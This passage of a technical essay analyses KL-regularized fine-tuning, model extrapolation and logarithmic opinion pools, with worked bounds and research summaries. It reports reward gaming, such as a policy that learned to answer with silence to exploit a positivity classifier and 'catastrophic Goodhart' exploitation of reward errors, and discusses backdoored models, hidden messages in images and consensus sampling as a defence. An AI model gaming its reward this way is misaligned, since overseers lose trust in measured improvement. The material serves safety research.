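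(1−λ) · KL(π‖p) + λ · KL(π‖q) = KL(π‖π_λ) − log Z(λ)

This holds because the two weights sum to 1, so the log π terms add up to a single log π, and the remaining terms add up to the logarithm of the unscaled mixture. The right-hand side is smallest when π equals the mixture. For λ between 0 and 1, the mixture is therefore the best compromise between staying close to p and to q, as in Heskes's derivation of the logarithmic pool.

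The identity still holds when λ is above 1, but the weight on KL(π‖p) is then negative. At λ = 2, the mixture minimizes 2·KL(π‖q) − KL(π‖p), so each nat of distance from the base model p lowers the score by 1. In the example, q scores −0.44. The mixture is 1.00 nats from q, which adds 2.01 to its score, and 3.55 nats from p, which brings the score down to −1.54.

The penalty for distance from q eventually exceeds the reward for distance from p, so a minimum usually exists. There is no minimum if Z is infinite, which can happen even with two ordinary models. Suppose p stops after each token with probability 3/4 and q with probability 1/2, and they agree on everything else. Texts average 1.3 tokens under p and 2 under q. The mixture over whole texts averages 3.4 tokens at λ = 1.5 and about 15 at λ = 1.9. At λ = 2 no mixture exists, because all lengths would have to be equally likely. With a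 maximum length, the mixture would exist but still favor long texts.

A similar split appears in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Guidance in these models combines the gradients of two log-densities with weights λ and 1−λ. In *Geometric Asymptotics of Score Mixing and Guidance in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Zuazua (2026) analyzed an idealized version with exact gradients. Near the end of generation, the process moves to reduce a weighted sum of the squared distances to two datasets, with the same weights λ and 1−λ. When λ is above 1, the second weight is negative, so moving away from the second dataset lowers the sum. They also show that certain stability bounds that always hold for interpolation can fail for extrapolation.

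*DeRaDiff* (2026), which applies the realignment method of Liu and colleagues to image models, reports that values of λ between 0 and 1 were the most stable and performed best. This result comes from one method for images, and some language models have done better with mild extrapolation.

### Two readings of an exponent above 1

Liu and colleagues describe λ above 1 as a weaker penalty for leaving the base model. The identity above gives distance from the base model a bonus. Both descriptions are correct, and they fit together because the reward in this case is itself made of distances:

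average of s over outputs from π = KL(π‖p) − KL(π‖q)

The mixture maximizes λ times this average minus KL(π‖p). Whatever the value of λ, each nat of distance from p lowers this objective by 1 through the KL penalty. It also raises the objective by λ through the reward, so the net weight on distance from p is λ − 1. This weight is negative for interpolation, zero at λ = 1 and positive for extrapolation.

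In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrite the objective in a third way, with q as the starting point. The mixture then maximizes (λ−1) times the average log ratio, minus KL(π‖q). The optimal policy is q itself at λ = 1, and it moves past q in the direction from p to q when λ is above 1.

The more helpful description depends on where q came from. "Weaker penalty" fits well if q is exactly the optimum for some designed reward, because distance from p is then valuable only when it comes with more reward. But if the log ratio contains errors or reflects differences nobody wanted, extrapolation amplifies those too, and "a bonus for being unlike p" is the better warning.

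Yang and colleagues tested this with on-policy distillation, a training method in which a student model writes texts and learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on them. The student was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and the teacher was a copy of it after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Across four sets of competition problems, the original student averaged 15.4% accuracy and the teacher 46.0%. With λ below 1, the distilled student's accuracy and answer length fell between those of the original student and the teacher. Its accuracy was 46.5% at λ = 1 and 48.0% at λ = 1.25. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the teacher only to 46.9%, so an undertrained teacher doesn't easily explain the gain.

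At λ = 1.5, however, training could become unstable and scores could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student was then exploiting tokens with excessively large log ratios. Answers also kept getting longer as λ rose, as in the example with two stopping probabilities.

A fixed λ also moves the mixture by different amounts at different tokens, since the distance depends on how much the log ratio varies there. *D^2-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) caps this distance by lowering the exponent at each token until the target is within a set number of nats of the teacher. The divergence never falls as the exponent grows, so bisection can find the right exponent.

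A cap of 1 nat applied at more than 60% of token positions early in training and typically at about a third later. The student, a 4-billion-parameter base model with an 8-billion-parameter teacher, averaged 47.2% on three sets of competition problems with the cap, 43.3% without it, and 34.2% without any extrapolation. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the four-point gain from the cap is less certain than the thirteen-point gain from extrapolation. For mathematics, at least, it helps to move some distance past the trained model in the direction that leads from the base model to it.

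### Guarantees for a bounded reward

If the reward has a lowest and a highest possible value, the exact optimum can't go arbitrarily far. Let R be the difference between the two values. The optimum multiplies the base model's probability of each text by e^(r/β)/Z. The numerator is at most e^(highest/β), and Z, being an average of e^(r/β) under p, is at least e^(lowest/β). Therefore

π*(y) / p(y) ≤ e^(R/β)

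The same limit applies to any set of texts, since it applies to every text in the set. By the same argument, no text or set of texts becomes less likely by more than this factor. The divergence is an average of log(π*/p), so it is at most R/β.

The variance formula gives a second limit. A quantity confined to a range R has a variance of at most R²/4, which it reaches when half the probability is at each end. In the optimum, r plays the part of s and 1/β the part of λ. Adding up the rate from 0 to 1/β gives

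KL(π*‖p) ≤ R² / (8β²)

This limit is the tighter of the two when R/β is below 8. For the model that gets half its answers right, with a reward of 0 or 1 and β = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 nats and the true divergence is 0.33 nats.

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the default penalty in direct preference optimization, the guarantees are much weaker. They allow an event to become e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely, so they don't rule out that an event with a probability of 1 in 22,000 under the base model becomes almost certain. The variance limit is 12.5 nats, which is worse than the simple limit of 10.

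Most events stay far below the limit. If the base model is right half the time, no policy can make right answers more than twice as likely. The factor approaches 22,000 only when high-reward texts are extremely rare under p. If the base model succeeds once in a million tries, the optimum at β = 0.1 succeeds about 2.2% of the time, or about 21,600 times as often. The divergence is only 0.19 nats, because the policy behaves like the base model in nearly all outputs.

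### Pass-or-fail rewards

For a reward that is 1 for success and 0 for failure, there is a limit that doesn't depend on β. Let g be the base model's success rate. The optimum can make successful texts at most 1/g times as likely, since their total probability can't exceed 1, and it never makes failing texts more likely. The average of log(π*/p) is therefore at most log(1/g):

KL(π*‖p) ≤ log(1/g)

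As β goes to zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to successful texts, and its divergence from the base model approaches this limit. The limit is 0.69 nats if the base model succeeds half the time, 4.6 nats if it succeeds once in 100 tries and 13.8 nats if it succeeds once in a million. At β = 0.1, the divergence can't exceed about 6.7 nats for any success rate, and it is largest when the base model succeeds about once in 2,400 tries.

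When the base model already does fairly well, the exact optimum therefore stays fairly close to it even without the penalty. This isn't guaranteed for a trained policy that gives the same right answer y every time. Such a policy's divergence from the base model is log(1/p(y)), which may be hundreds of nats for a long text.

Extrapolation past a second model has the same kind of limit. If the output with the highest log ratio has probability p(y), the divergence never exceeds log(1/p(y)). In the three-outcome example, this limit is log 100, or 4.6 nats. The limits based on R don't apply here, because a log ratio has no fixed range.

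### How little a small divergence rules out

If high-reward texts are rare enough, a policy can make them enormously more likely without moving far in KL divergence. Fang and colleagues prove a limit on this for a single token, and the same argument works for whole texts. If an event has probability ρ under the starting distribution and a policy is within ε nats of it, the policy gives the event a probability of at most

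(ε + log 2) / log(1/ρ)

With a budget of 1 nat, an event with a starting probability of 1 in 100 can reach at most 37%. This limit is nearly exact in the example, where λ = 1.25 takes the mixture 1.01 nats from p and gives the third output 36%. For an event that starts at 1 in a million, the limit is 12%, and an exact calculation gives 9.5%. The limit goes to zero as the event gets rarer, but slowly, because it is inversely proportional to the size of the logarithm of the starting probability. Making an event 10,000 times rarer lowers the limit only by a factor of about three.

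This matters little if the rare event is worth 1 point. It matters a great deal if the reward can be a million.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examine a reward r that has no upper limit and equals the true value V of a text plus an error X. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−t·x) for every t > 0. If r is heavy-tailed, the average of e^(r/β) is infinite for every β, so no optimum exists at any penalty. This is worse than the earlier example with one point per token, where a large enough β still made Z finite.

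The proof constructs policies with arbitrarily high average reward and almost no divergence from the base model. Suppose the base model's reward exceeds a level t with probability 1/t³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the base model, gains at least about 10 points of average reward at a divergence of 0.15 nats. A policy that instead produces rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs gains at least as much at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. The divergence can shrink this way because, as t rises, the reward per output grows faster than the divergence needed to produce such outputs at a given rate.

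If the large rewards come from errors, the true value V doesn't rise with them. Kwa and colleagues prove that when V is light-tailed, its average must approach the base model's as the divergence goes to zero. The policy then has a very high measured reward, a tiny divergence and no real improvement. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

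They also prove a result for light-tailed errors. If these errors are independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the average true value grow without limit. This can fail without independence. In one of their examples, texts with true values between −1 and 1 have large errors and all other texts have none. Selecting for higher and higher scores then picks almost only texts in that range, so their true value stays at 1 or less, even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero.

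Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for strings with very high scores. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain only 0.03 points of reward at most, despite being 13.35 nats from the chat model. The search covered a tiny fraction of the possible strings and can't rule out better ones.

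A program with a maximum text length has finitely many outputs, so its reward is bounded and never heavy-tailed. The guarantee from the previous sections applies, but it is useless if R is in the millions. Clipping the reward to a small range makes it useful again. Kwa and colleagues caution that clipping can distort the goal. An agent that trades stocks, for instance, would treat a large loss and a ruinous one the same.

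The theorem also doesn't predict that training will find the worst policies. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow, in which case true value may grow too. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked so far. Because learned rewards lead to over-optimization in experiments and their errors appear to be light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value.

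The log ratio s of two proper models can't have heavy tails in this sense. The average of q/p over outputs from p is at most 1, so the probability under p that s exceeds x is at most e^(−x). The mixture therefore always exists up to λ = 1. Beyond 1 it may not exist, as in the example with two stopping probabilities.

### When the base model allows bad behavior

All these guarantees compare the policy with the base model, so they do not show whether the base model is safe. Suppose the third output in the example is harmful, and the people whose writing p learned from would never produce it. The 1% probability that p gives it is then an error of imitation. The divergence from p to those people's distribution is infinite, and so is the divergence from every mixture in the table, including the one at λ = 0.5, which is only 0.04 nats from p.

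In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that such errors are unavoidable in a good imitator and easy for a capable policy to exploit. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every hypothesis about how a trusted person acts and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. One hypothesis is that the person always behaves normally, and another is that the person behaves normally until some new kind of event occurs and then does whatever maximizes the reward. Both make identical predictions before the event, so no amount of earlier data can separate them. The second hypothesis's description is longer only by what it takes to specify the event, the reward and the search for a good policy.

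The imitator is an arithmetic mixture of its hypotheses. If the second hypothesis has weight w, the imitator gives the reward-maximizing behavior a probability of at least w. A policy can then adopt that behavior permanently with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most log(1/w) nats, which is the pass-or-fail limit with w in place of g. If the extra description takes 20 bits, the divergence is at most 13.9 nats, however long the policy keeps acting. More training data helps very slowly, because it only makes the simplest event that has never happened a little more complex.

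This ideal imitator can't run on any computer, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea with Mixtral, an openly available language model. In a simulated conversation, Mixtral wrote a student's lines and a fine-tuned policy wrote a teacher's. The reward was a small classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The policy had a fixed budget of KL divergence from Mixtral for each 256-token conversation.

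With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, evidently more than conversation would earn. The policy used most of its budget in the first few turns to establish a pattern of silence. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the policy moved in the same direction with moderate success. GPT-3.5 Turbo, as judge, preferred Mixtral's own teacher to the 20-nat policy in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy in 85%.

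A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, as does a reward range of 1 with β = 0.1. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. This is a guess about the data, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute for a teacher who ignores a student's apology. If it is right, the policy is within 10 nats of Mixtral but farther than that from the people Mixtral imitates. The behavior was unhelpful rather than dangerous, and the experiment didn't test the theory's claim that reward-maximizing behavior has a short description.

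As a remedy, they propose a more cautious base model. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns, and it requests help from a person with the remaining probability. If the true description of the trusted person is among those hypotheses, the cautious model never assigns an action a higher probability than the person does. A model that stays close to the cautious model is then guaranteed to stay at least as close to the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious model for a large model.

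Commenters on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* questioned the goal. One wrote that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another thought that people can judge results in more situations than they can demonstrate behavior, and could reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps they would never have taken. Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach limits how far a system can surpass people. The objection is a reason to want a larger distance from the base model, but it doesn't make a small distance any more protective.

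### Small distances add up over a long text

Divergences add up across tokens, so a change that looks negligible at one token can be large over the whole text. If a model faced the three-outcome choice at each of 100 tokens, its divergence from the base model would be 4.2 nats at λ = 0.5, 44 nats at λ = 1 and about 355 nats at λ = 2. The rare output would be absent from 37% of the base model's texts, but from fewer than 1% of the mixture's texts at λ = 0.5.

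The same addition applies to methods that select among samples. Drawing K texts from the base model and keeping the best one gives a divergence of at most log K − (K−1)/K, or 0.96 nats for K = 6. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead chooses the best of K continuations for each block of tokens, which multiplies this limit by the number of blocks. With four blocks and K = 6, the limit is 3.8 nats. The paper compares methods only at total divergences below 10 nats, because earlier work had found clear signs of overfitting beyond that.

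A policy can change a lot even when its average divergence per token is low. In the conversations with Mixtral, 10 nats over 256 tokens is about 0.04 nats per token, less than half the divergence that squaring the four-word distribution produces. Cohen and colleagues lowered the average further by lengthening the conversations while keeping the total divergence budget fixed. Empty replies became no rarer with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, because switching to them added to the divergence only once and more of the conversation remained afterward. They recommend that developers watch the total divergence. In their early attempts with a constant penalty per token, the penalty no longer restrained the policy once it had found a strategy with a high enough reward, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything.

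## What a mixture guarantees to each model in it

The guarantees so far compare a policy with a single base model. A logarithmic opinion pool, whose exponents are non-negative and sum to one, also gives some protection to each of its other members. (Negative exponents remove this protection.) For n models P₁ to Pₙ with weights w₁ to wₙ, the pool is

P(y) = P₁(y)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(y)^wₙ / Z

### The veto and the partial veto

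Any model with a positive weight has the veto that Heskes described, because the product is zero for any output to which that model gives zero probability. If every output has zero probability under at least one model, Z is zero and the pool is undefined. Softmax never produces a zero, so for language models the strict veto matters only when a program removes tokens before mixing.

A small probability gives a partial veto. For any set A of outputs,

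P(A) ≤ P₁(A)^w₁ · … · Pₙ(A)^wₙ / Z

The proof starts by dividing each model's probability for each output in A by the total probability that the model gives to A, which produces n distributions over A. A weighted geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so the sum over A of the weighted geometric means of these distributions is at most 1. Multiplying by the weighted geometric mean of the totals and dividing by Z gives the bound, which is a case of Hölder's inequality. If A contains every output, the same argument shows that Z is at most 1, and Z equals 1 only if the models are identical.

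A model's influence depends on its weight. If one of two equally weighted models gives an event a probability of 1 in a million, it contributes a factor of 1/1,000 to the bound. In a pool of ten equally weighted models, a model that gives the event the same probability contributes a factor of only about 1/4.

### Disagreement weakens the protection

The bound divides by Z, and Z is small when the models disagree. Balsubramani (2026) proves in *Information from coincidences* that the earlier result for two models holds for any number. The weighted average of the KL divergences from the pool to its members is −log Z, the lowest that any distribution can achieve. Because no divergence is negative, KL(P‖Pᵢ) is also at most −log(Z)/wᵢ for each model.

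Suppose two equally weighted models each give a harmful output a probability of 0.1%. They split the rest between two harmless outputs, A and B, and the second model's probabilities for A and B are the reverse of the first's.

| First model on A | First model on B | Z | Harmful output in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.95% | 49.95% | 1 | 0.10% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 0.60 | 0.17% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.19 | 0.53% |
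| 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.064 | 1.6% |
| 99.8999% | 0.0001% | 0.003 | 33% |

As in the earlier 98% example, rescaling favors an outcome to which both models assign low probability. Here the mixture's probability for it rises from 0.1% to 33% as Z falls. The linear pool would give it 0.1% in every row, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest input.

Z is easy to compute for a single token, so it can be used to detect disagreement between predictions. Balsubramani compared next-token predictions under groups of related prompts. Statistics based on Z distinguished groups whose predictions agreed from those whose predictions didn't, without labeled data.

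### Updating on evidence and merging outcomes

The logarithmic pool commutes with Bayesian updating. Updating multiplies each model's probability for y by the same likelihood L(y) and rescales. Since the weights sum to one, the powers of L(y) in the pool multiply to a single L(y), so updating before pooling gives the same distribution as updating after. Tilting by a reward also commutes with pooling, because it multiplies each model's probability by the same factor e^(r/β) and rescales.

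The linear pool doesn't have this property. Suppose two equally weighted models assigned probabilities of 90% and 10% to the evidence. Updating each model before pooling leaves their weights equal, but pooling before updating gives the first model nine times the weight of the second, because it predicted the evidence better.

The linear pool instead gives the same result whether outcomes are merged before or after pooling, since a sum of averages equals the average of the sums. The logarithmic pool does not, as the last row of the table shows. Merging A and B into a single harmless outcome before pooling makes the models' distributions identical, and the harmful output gets 0.1%, compared with 33% if A and B are merged after pooling. Merging can never make two distributions easier to tell apart. This is the data processing inequality, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*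 (2012) uses to reduce a general bound to one event and its complement. Comparing the models on a few broad categories can therefore miss the disagreement that makes Z small.

No reasonable rule commutes with both merging and updating. Pennock and Wellman report theorems by Genest about rules that return the shared opinion when all the experts agree. Among these rules, only linear pools commute with merging, and only logarithmic pools commute with updating. A rule that commutes with both must always return the opinion of one fixed expert.

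The pools also treat independence differently. In an example from Pennock and Wellman, two experts agree that two events are independent. One expert gives the events probabilities of 50% and 50%, and the other gives them 80% and 60%. The equal-weight linear pool gives them 65% and 55%. Independence would then require a joint probability of 35.75%, but the pool gives 36.5%. The logarithmic pool keeps the two events independent, but it generally fails to do so when there is a third event that depends on both.

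Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the choice of pooling method should depend on what the pool is for. Linear pooling can be a fair procedure, and it resists manipulation of the agenda, because nobody can change the collective probability of snow by adding hail to the list of events. But they don't think it makes good use of the experts' information, so for that purpose they recommend geometric pooling when the experts share their information and multiplying the probabilities when each expert has private information. Language models trained on much the same text are closer to the shared-information case, which favors geometric pooling over a plain product.

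### Combining models to prevent copying

A model can memorize a text that appears in its training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, use a second model that was not trained on the text to suppress it. They split the training data into two parts, train a model on each, and combine the models q₁ and q₂ into the equal-weight pool √(q₁·q₂)/Z. If each copyrighted work appears in only one training example, at least one of the two models was not trained on it.

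A model is k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work, it diverges by at most k bits from a model trained without that work. For the pool, k is at most −2·log₂ Z, which is the guarantee above with both weights equal to one half. Z is 1 minus the squared Hellinger distance between the two models, which measures how little they overlap.

Even when the KL divergence is small, a rare event can be much more likely under the pool than under the safe model. To bound the probability of copying, Vyas and colleagues therefore also assume that the log ratio between the pool and the safe model is rarely far from its average. Their second method avoids this assumption by taking the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and then rescaling. An event's probability is then at most its probability under the safe model divided by 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest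 difference between the probabilities that q₁ and q₂ give to the same event.

In their example, each of two models reproduces its own memorized text half the time and otherwise samples from a common distribution that contains neither text. Both combinations equal the common distribution, so they never reproduce either text, and they are only 1 bit from each model.

When the safe model's probability is small but not zero, the minimum gives much stronger protection than the geometric mean. Suppose q₁ reproduces a text half the time and q₂ would produce it by chance once in 10^30 tries. The Hölder bound limits the geometric pool's probability of producing the text to about 7 in 10^16, divided by Z. The minimum's probability is limited to 1 in 10^30, divided by 1 − TV. If a work can appear in up to m training examples, the training data must be split into m+1 parts to ensure that one of them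 is clean. With ten parts, the clean model's exponent is only 1/10, so its factor in the Hölder bound is 1 in 1,000, while the minimum keeps the full factor of 1 in 10^30.

Vyas and colleagues also tested both methods one token at a time, using language models trained on separate parts of a web text collection. The original models with 350 million parameters had a cross-entropy loss of 3.2 (lower is better), compared with 3.13 for the geometric pool and 3.16 for the minimum. The average value of k per token was 1.7% of the entropy for the geometric pool and 7% for the minimum. Both percentages were higher for smaller models. If k stayed at these averages throughout a text, the probability of copying the text would fall exponentially with its length, but Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions behind this argument don't strictly hold.

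The guarantee also depends on the prompt. If a user pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks for a copy, the safe model will reproduce it, so the combined model may too. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a near access-free model can still enable verbatim copying. The definition covers a single prompt that is independent of the training data, but not many prompts together or a prompt derived from a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

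### Abstaining when the models disagree

Rescaling is what turned a 0.1% risk into 33% in the table. A sampler can avoid this by sometimes returning nothing. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, give a method for k models of which some number s are safe, without knowing which ones. In each round it does the following:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it.
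2. It computes the output's probability under every model.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.

If the algorithm accepts no output in R rounds, it abstains. An output to which only one model assigns high probability is unlikely to be accepted, so a single malicious model has little influence.

For every set of unsafe outputs, the probability of returning one of them is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. This bound holds without any assumption about overlap or any definition of what is unsafe. The chance of abstaining is exactly (1−Z)^R, where Z is now the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities the models give that output. If more than half of the models are safe and all the safe ones share an overlap of Δ, the chance of abstaining is at most (1−Δ/s)^R.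 With three models, two safe and overlapping by 0.2, this limit is 0.9^R, which falls below 10% after 22 rounds.

In the last row of the table, with s = 1 and one round, this method abstains 99.9% of the time and returns the harmful output 0.1% of the time. Nearly all of its few answers are therefore harmful. With 1,000 rounds it would answer 63% of the time, almost always harmfully, so the number of rounds R has to stay small compared with 1 divided by the risk.

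Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on hidden messages in images, which can be impossible to detect by looking at the image. Two sources sampled normally from the image model Janus-Pro-7B, and a third source used it to hide a fictitious 20-digit card number. Picking a source at random would give a hidden message one time in three. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling returned no hidden messages. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe images reaches 12%. The test was also easy, because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely.

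Separately trained language models may overlap very little on long texts, in which case the method would nearly always abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap on yes-or-no decisions and tightly specified answers. They also expect the method to work better against a backdoor planted in one model than against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safety training), since some jailbreaks work on many models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) modifies the algorithm to abstain less. It stores rejected outputs and, after the last round, flips a coin to either abstain or return one of the stored outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. The original bound doesn't apply to these outputs because it covers only accepted ones.

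### Models as subagents

So far a guarantee has meant that a pool won't produce anything to which one of its models assigns very low probability. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) asks for a stronger guarantee, that every member be better off in the pool. The paper treats a language model as a combination of subagents, each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes. A subagent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. Averaging these utilities and applying softmax produces the logarithmic pool.

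A member's gain from joining is its average utility under the pool P minus its average utility under its own distribution Pᵢ. Adding and subtracting the average of log P under the pool gives

gain = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

where H is entropy. The divergence is never negative, so a member can gain only if the pool has lower entropy than the member does. Everyone gains only if the pool is sharper than every member, by more than its divergence from that member.

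With two outcomes, two members can't both gain. If member i gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the member's gain is (x − xᵢ) · log(xᵢ/(1−xᵢ)). The pool averages log odds, so x lies between the two members' probabilities. If both members favor the same outcome, the more confident one loses. If they favor different outcomes, both lose. For example, if two members give the first outcome probabilities of 60% and 90%, the pool gives it 79%. The first member gains 0.08 nats and the second loses 0.25.

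Linear pooling can't benefit every model either, however many outcomes there are. The entropy of an arithmetic mixture is at least the weighted average of its models' entropies, and strictly higher if the models differ. In that case the weighted sum of their gains is negative, so at least one model loses.

With three or more outcomes, everyone can gain from a logarithmic pool. The construction by Lee and colleagues gives the members a shared favorite and a different second choice each:

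| Outcome | First member | Second member | Equal-weight pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared favorite | 89.9% | 89.9% | 97.8% |
| First member's second choice | 10% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Second member's second choice | 0.1% | 10% | 1.1% |

Entropy falls by 0.213 nats, from 0.333 for each member to 0.120 for the pool. The pool's divergence from each member is 0.084 nats, so each member gains the difference, 0.129 nats. Each member gives almost no probability to the other's second most likely outcome, so pooling nearly eliminates both of those outcomes, and rescaling moves the lost probability to the outcome that is most likely under both members.

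Lee and colleagues prove that for some groups, no choice of positive weights lets every member gain. They also show that a member can gain while one of its subagents loses.

Lee and colleagues apply this model to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model toward a desirable persona makes the opposite persona easier to elicit. Giving the good persona more weight shifts the pool toward it. If the pool must stay close to where it was, an opposing persona must gain weight or personas that agree with the good one must lose weight to cancel the shift. This conclusion depends heavily on the requirement to stay close. They present the analysis as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have identified such personas in a particular network.

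### Is log-probability a measure of welfare?

Under this utility, a subagent's average utility is highest when its most likely outcome is certain. The four-word distribution for "So long and thanks for" has an average utility of −1.21 nats under itself, but −0.81 nats if the next word is always "all". A subagent's own distribution therefore does not maximize its average utility, unless that distribution is uniform or assigns all its probability to one outcome.

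Much of the apparent benefit of cooperation comes from sharpening. In the three-outcome example, the first member would gain 0.200 nats by sampling from its own distribution at temperature 0.5, more than the 0.129 nats it gains from the pool.

Lee and colleagues justify the utility by noting that language models learn by maximizing the log-probability of their training data. This gives little support to the utility as a measure of welfare, because training and the welfare calculation vary different things. Training adjusts the model inside the logarithm to fit fixed data, so the best model matches the data's variety. The welfare calculation changes how often each outcome occurs while the distribution inside the logarithm stays fixed, which favors certainty.

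The pool maximizes the weighted average of its members' average log-probabilities plus the entropy of the outcomes, so a more consistent measure of each member's gain would include entropy too. Adding entropy to a member's average log-probability gives −KL(P‖Pᵢ), which is highest when P is the member's own distribution, so no member could gain by joining a pool. The result on mutual gain therefore depends on counting entropy when forming the pool but ignoring it when judging whether each member is better off.

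The original utility is still defensible if probabilities express strength of preference. A hungry agent that gives 90% to eating and 10% to going without presumably doesn't want to go hungry one time in ten, so under this interpretation certainty is better for the agent. But when a model's second choice is another good answer, under the same interpretation, losing useful variety counts as a gain.

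### Geometric rationality

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022) collects methods that tend to maximize the average logarithm of a quantity, or equivalently its geometric mean. These include Kelly betting, which sizes bets to maximize the average logarithm of wealth, and Nash bargaining, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains from an agreement. Opinion pools also combine parties by averaging logarithms, though Garrabrant doesn't list them.

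*respecting your local preferences* applies Nash bargaining inside a single agent, two-thirds of which wants to save the world and one-third of which wants to play video games. If each part cares only about its share of the time, the weighted bargain maximizes (2/3)·log t + (1/3)·log(1−t), where t is the share spent on saving the world. The maximum is at t = 2/3. Neither part can end up with nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The veto in a logarithmic pool works the same way.

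The bargain takes the logarithm of each part's average utility over everything that happens, so a mixture of activities can beat any single activity. The measure used by Lee and colleagues instead averages the logarithms of individual outcomes' probabilities, so the best single outcome does at least as well as any mixture. Garrabrant accepts that geometric rationality sometimes recommends choosing at random and therefore violates the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for maximizing expected utility.

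## Why mixing token by token differs from mixing whole texts

The formula for the KL-regularized optimum and the guarantees of an opinion pool apply to mixtures over whole texts, but programs usually mix the models and rescale at each token. Even with the same exponents, the two procedures can favor opposite outputs.

### Squaring one model in two ways

Suppose a model starts a text with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. Six equally likely endings can follow A, and only one can follow B. Each of the six texts that start with A then has a probability of 10%, and the one text that starts with B has a probability of 40%.

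If we square the probabilities of whole texts, each of the six texts that start with A scores 0.01 and the text that starts with B scores 0.16. After rescaling, the text that starts with B has a probability of 73%. If we square token by token instead, the first tokens score 0.36 and 0.16, so the text starts with A 69% of the time. Squaring at the second token doesn't change this, because squaring six equal probabilities and rescaling leaves them equal.

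Squaring is supposed to favor likely texts, but squaring token by token lowers the probability of the most likely text from 40% to 31%. It also lowers the average log-probability of the output under the original model from −1.75 to −1.88, while squaring whole texts raises it to −1.29. The whole-text square is the KL-regularized optimum when the reward is the model's own log-probability and β is 1. The token-level version is 0.38 nats from that optimum and the original model is only 0.23 nats from it, so squaring token by token does worse on this objective than leaving the model unchanged.

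Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that lowering the temperature at each token doesn't in general sample from a power of the whole-text distribution, and they call the belief that it does a common misconception. To weigh a token, the whole-text version raises the probability of each continuation to a power and then adds the results, while the token-level version adds the probabilities first and then raises the sum to the power. The whole-text version therefore gives more weight to tokens with a few likely continuations than to tokens with many unlikely ones. Karan and Du think this is valuable for reasoning, where one bad token can commit a model to a wrong path, and they report large gains in accuracy from sampling this way.

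### The continuation factor

The same calculation for two models shows what token-level mixing leaves out. Let a be a possible next token and c a continuation after it. Adding up the whole-text scores of all texts that start with a gives

sum over c of [p(a) · p(c|a)]^(1−λ) · [q(a) · q(c|a)]^λ = p(a)^(1−λ) · q(a)^λ · F(a)

F(a) = sum over c of p(c|a)^(1−λ) · q(c|a)^λ

Token-level mixing weights each token a by p(a)^(1−λ) · q(a)^λ and leaves out the continuation factor F(a). This factor is the mixture's total probability, before rescaling, over everything that might follow a.

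For interpolation, F(a) is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the two models assign the same probabilities to everything after a. Suppose models p and q both start with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time, and only one ending can follow B. After A, p gives one ending 99% and another 1%, and q does the reverse. With equal weights, token-level mixing still starts with A 60% of the time, even though each ending that can follow has a probability of only 1% under one of the models. F(A) is 0.20 and F(B) is 1, so the whole-text mixture starts with A only 23% of the time.

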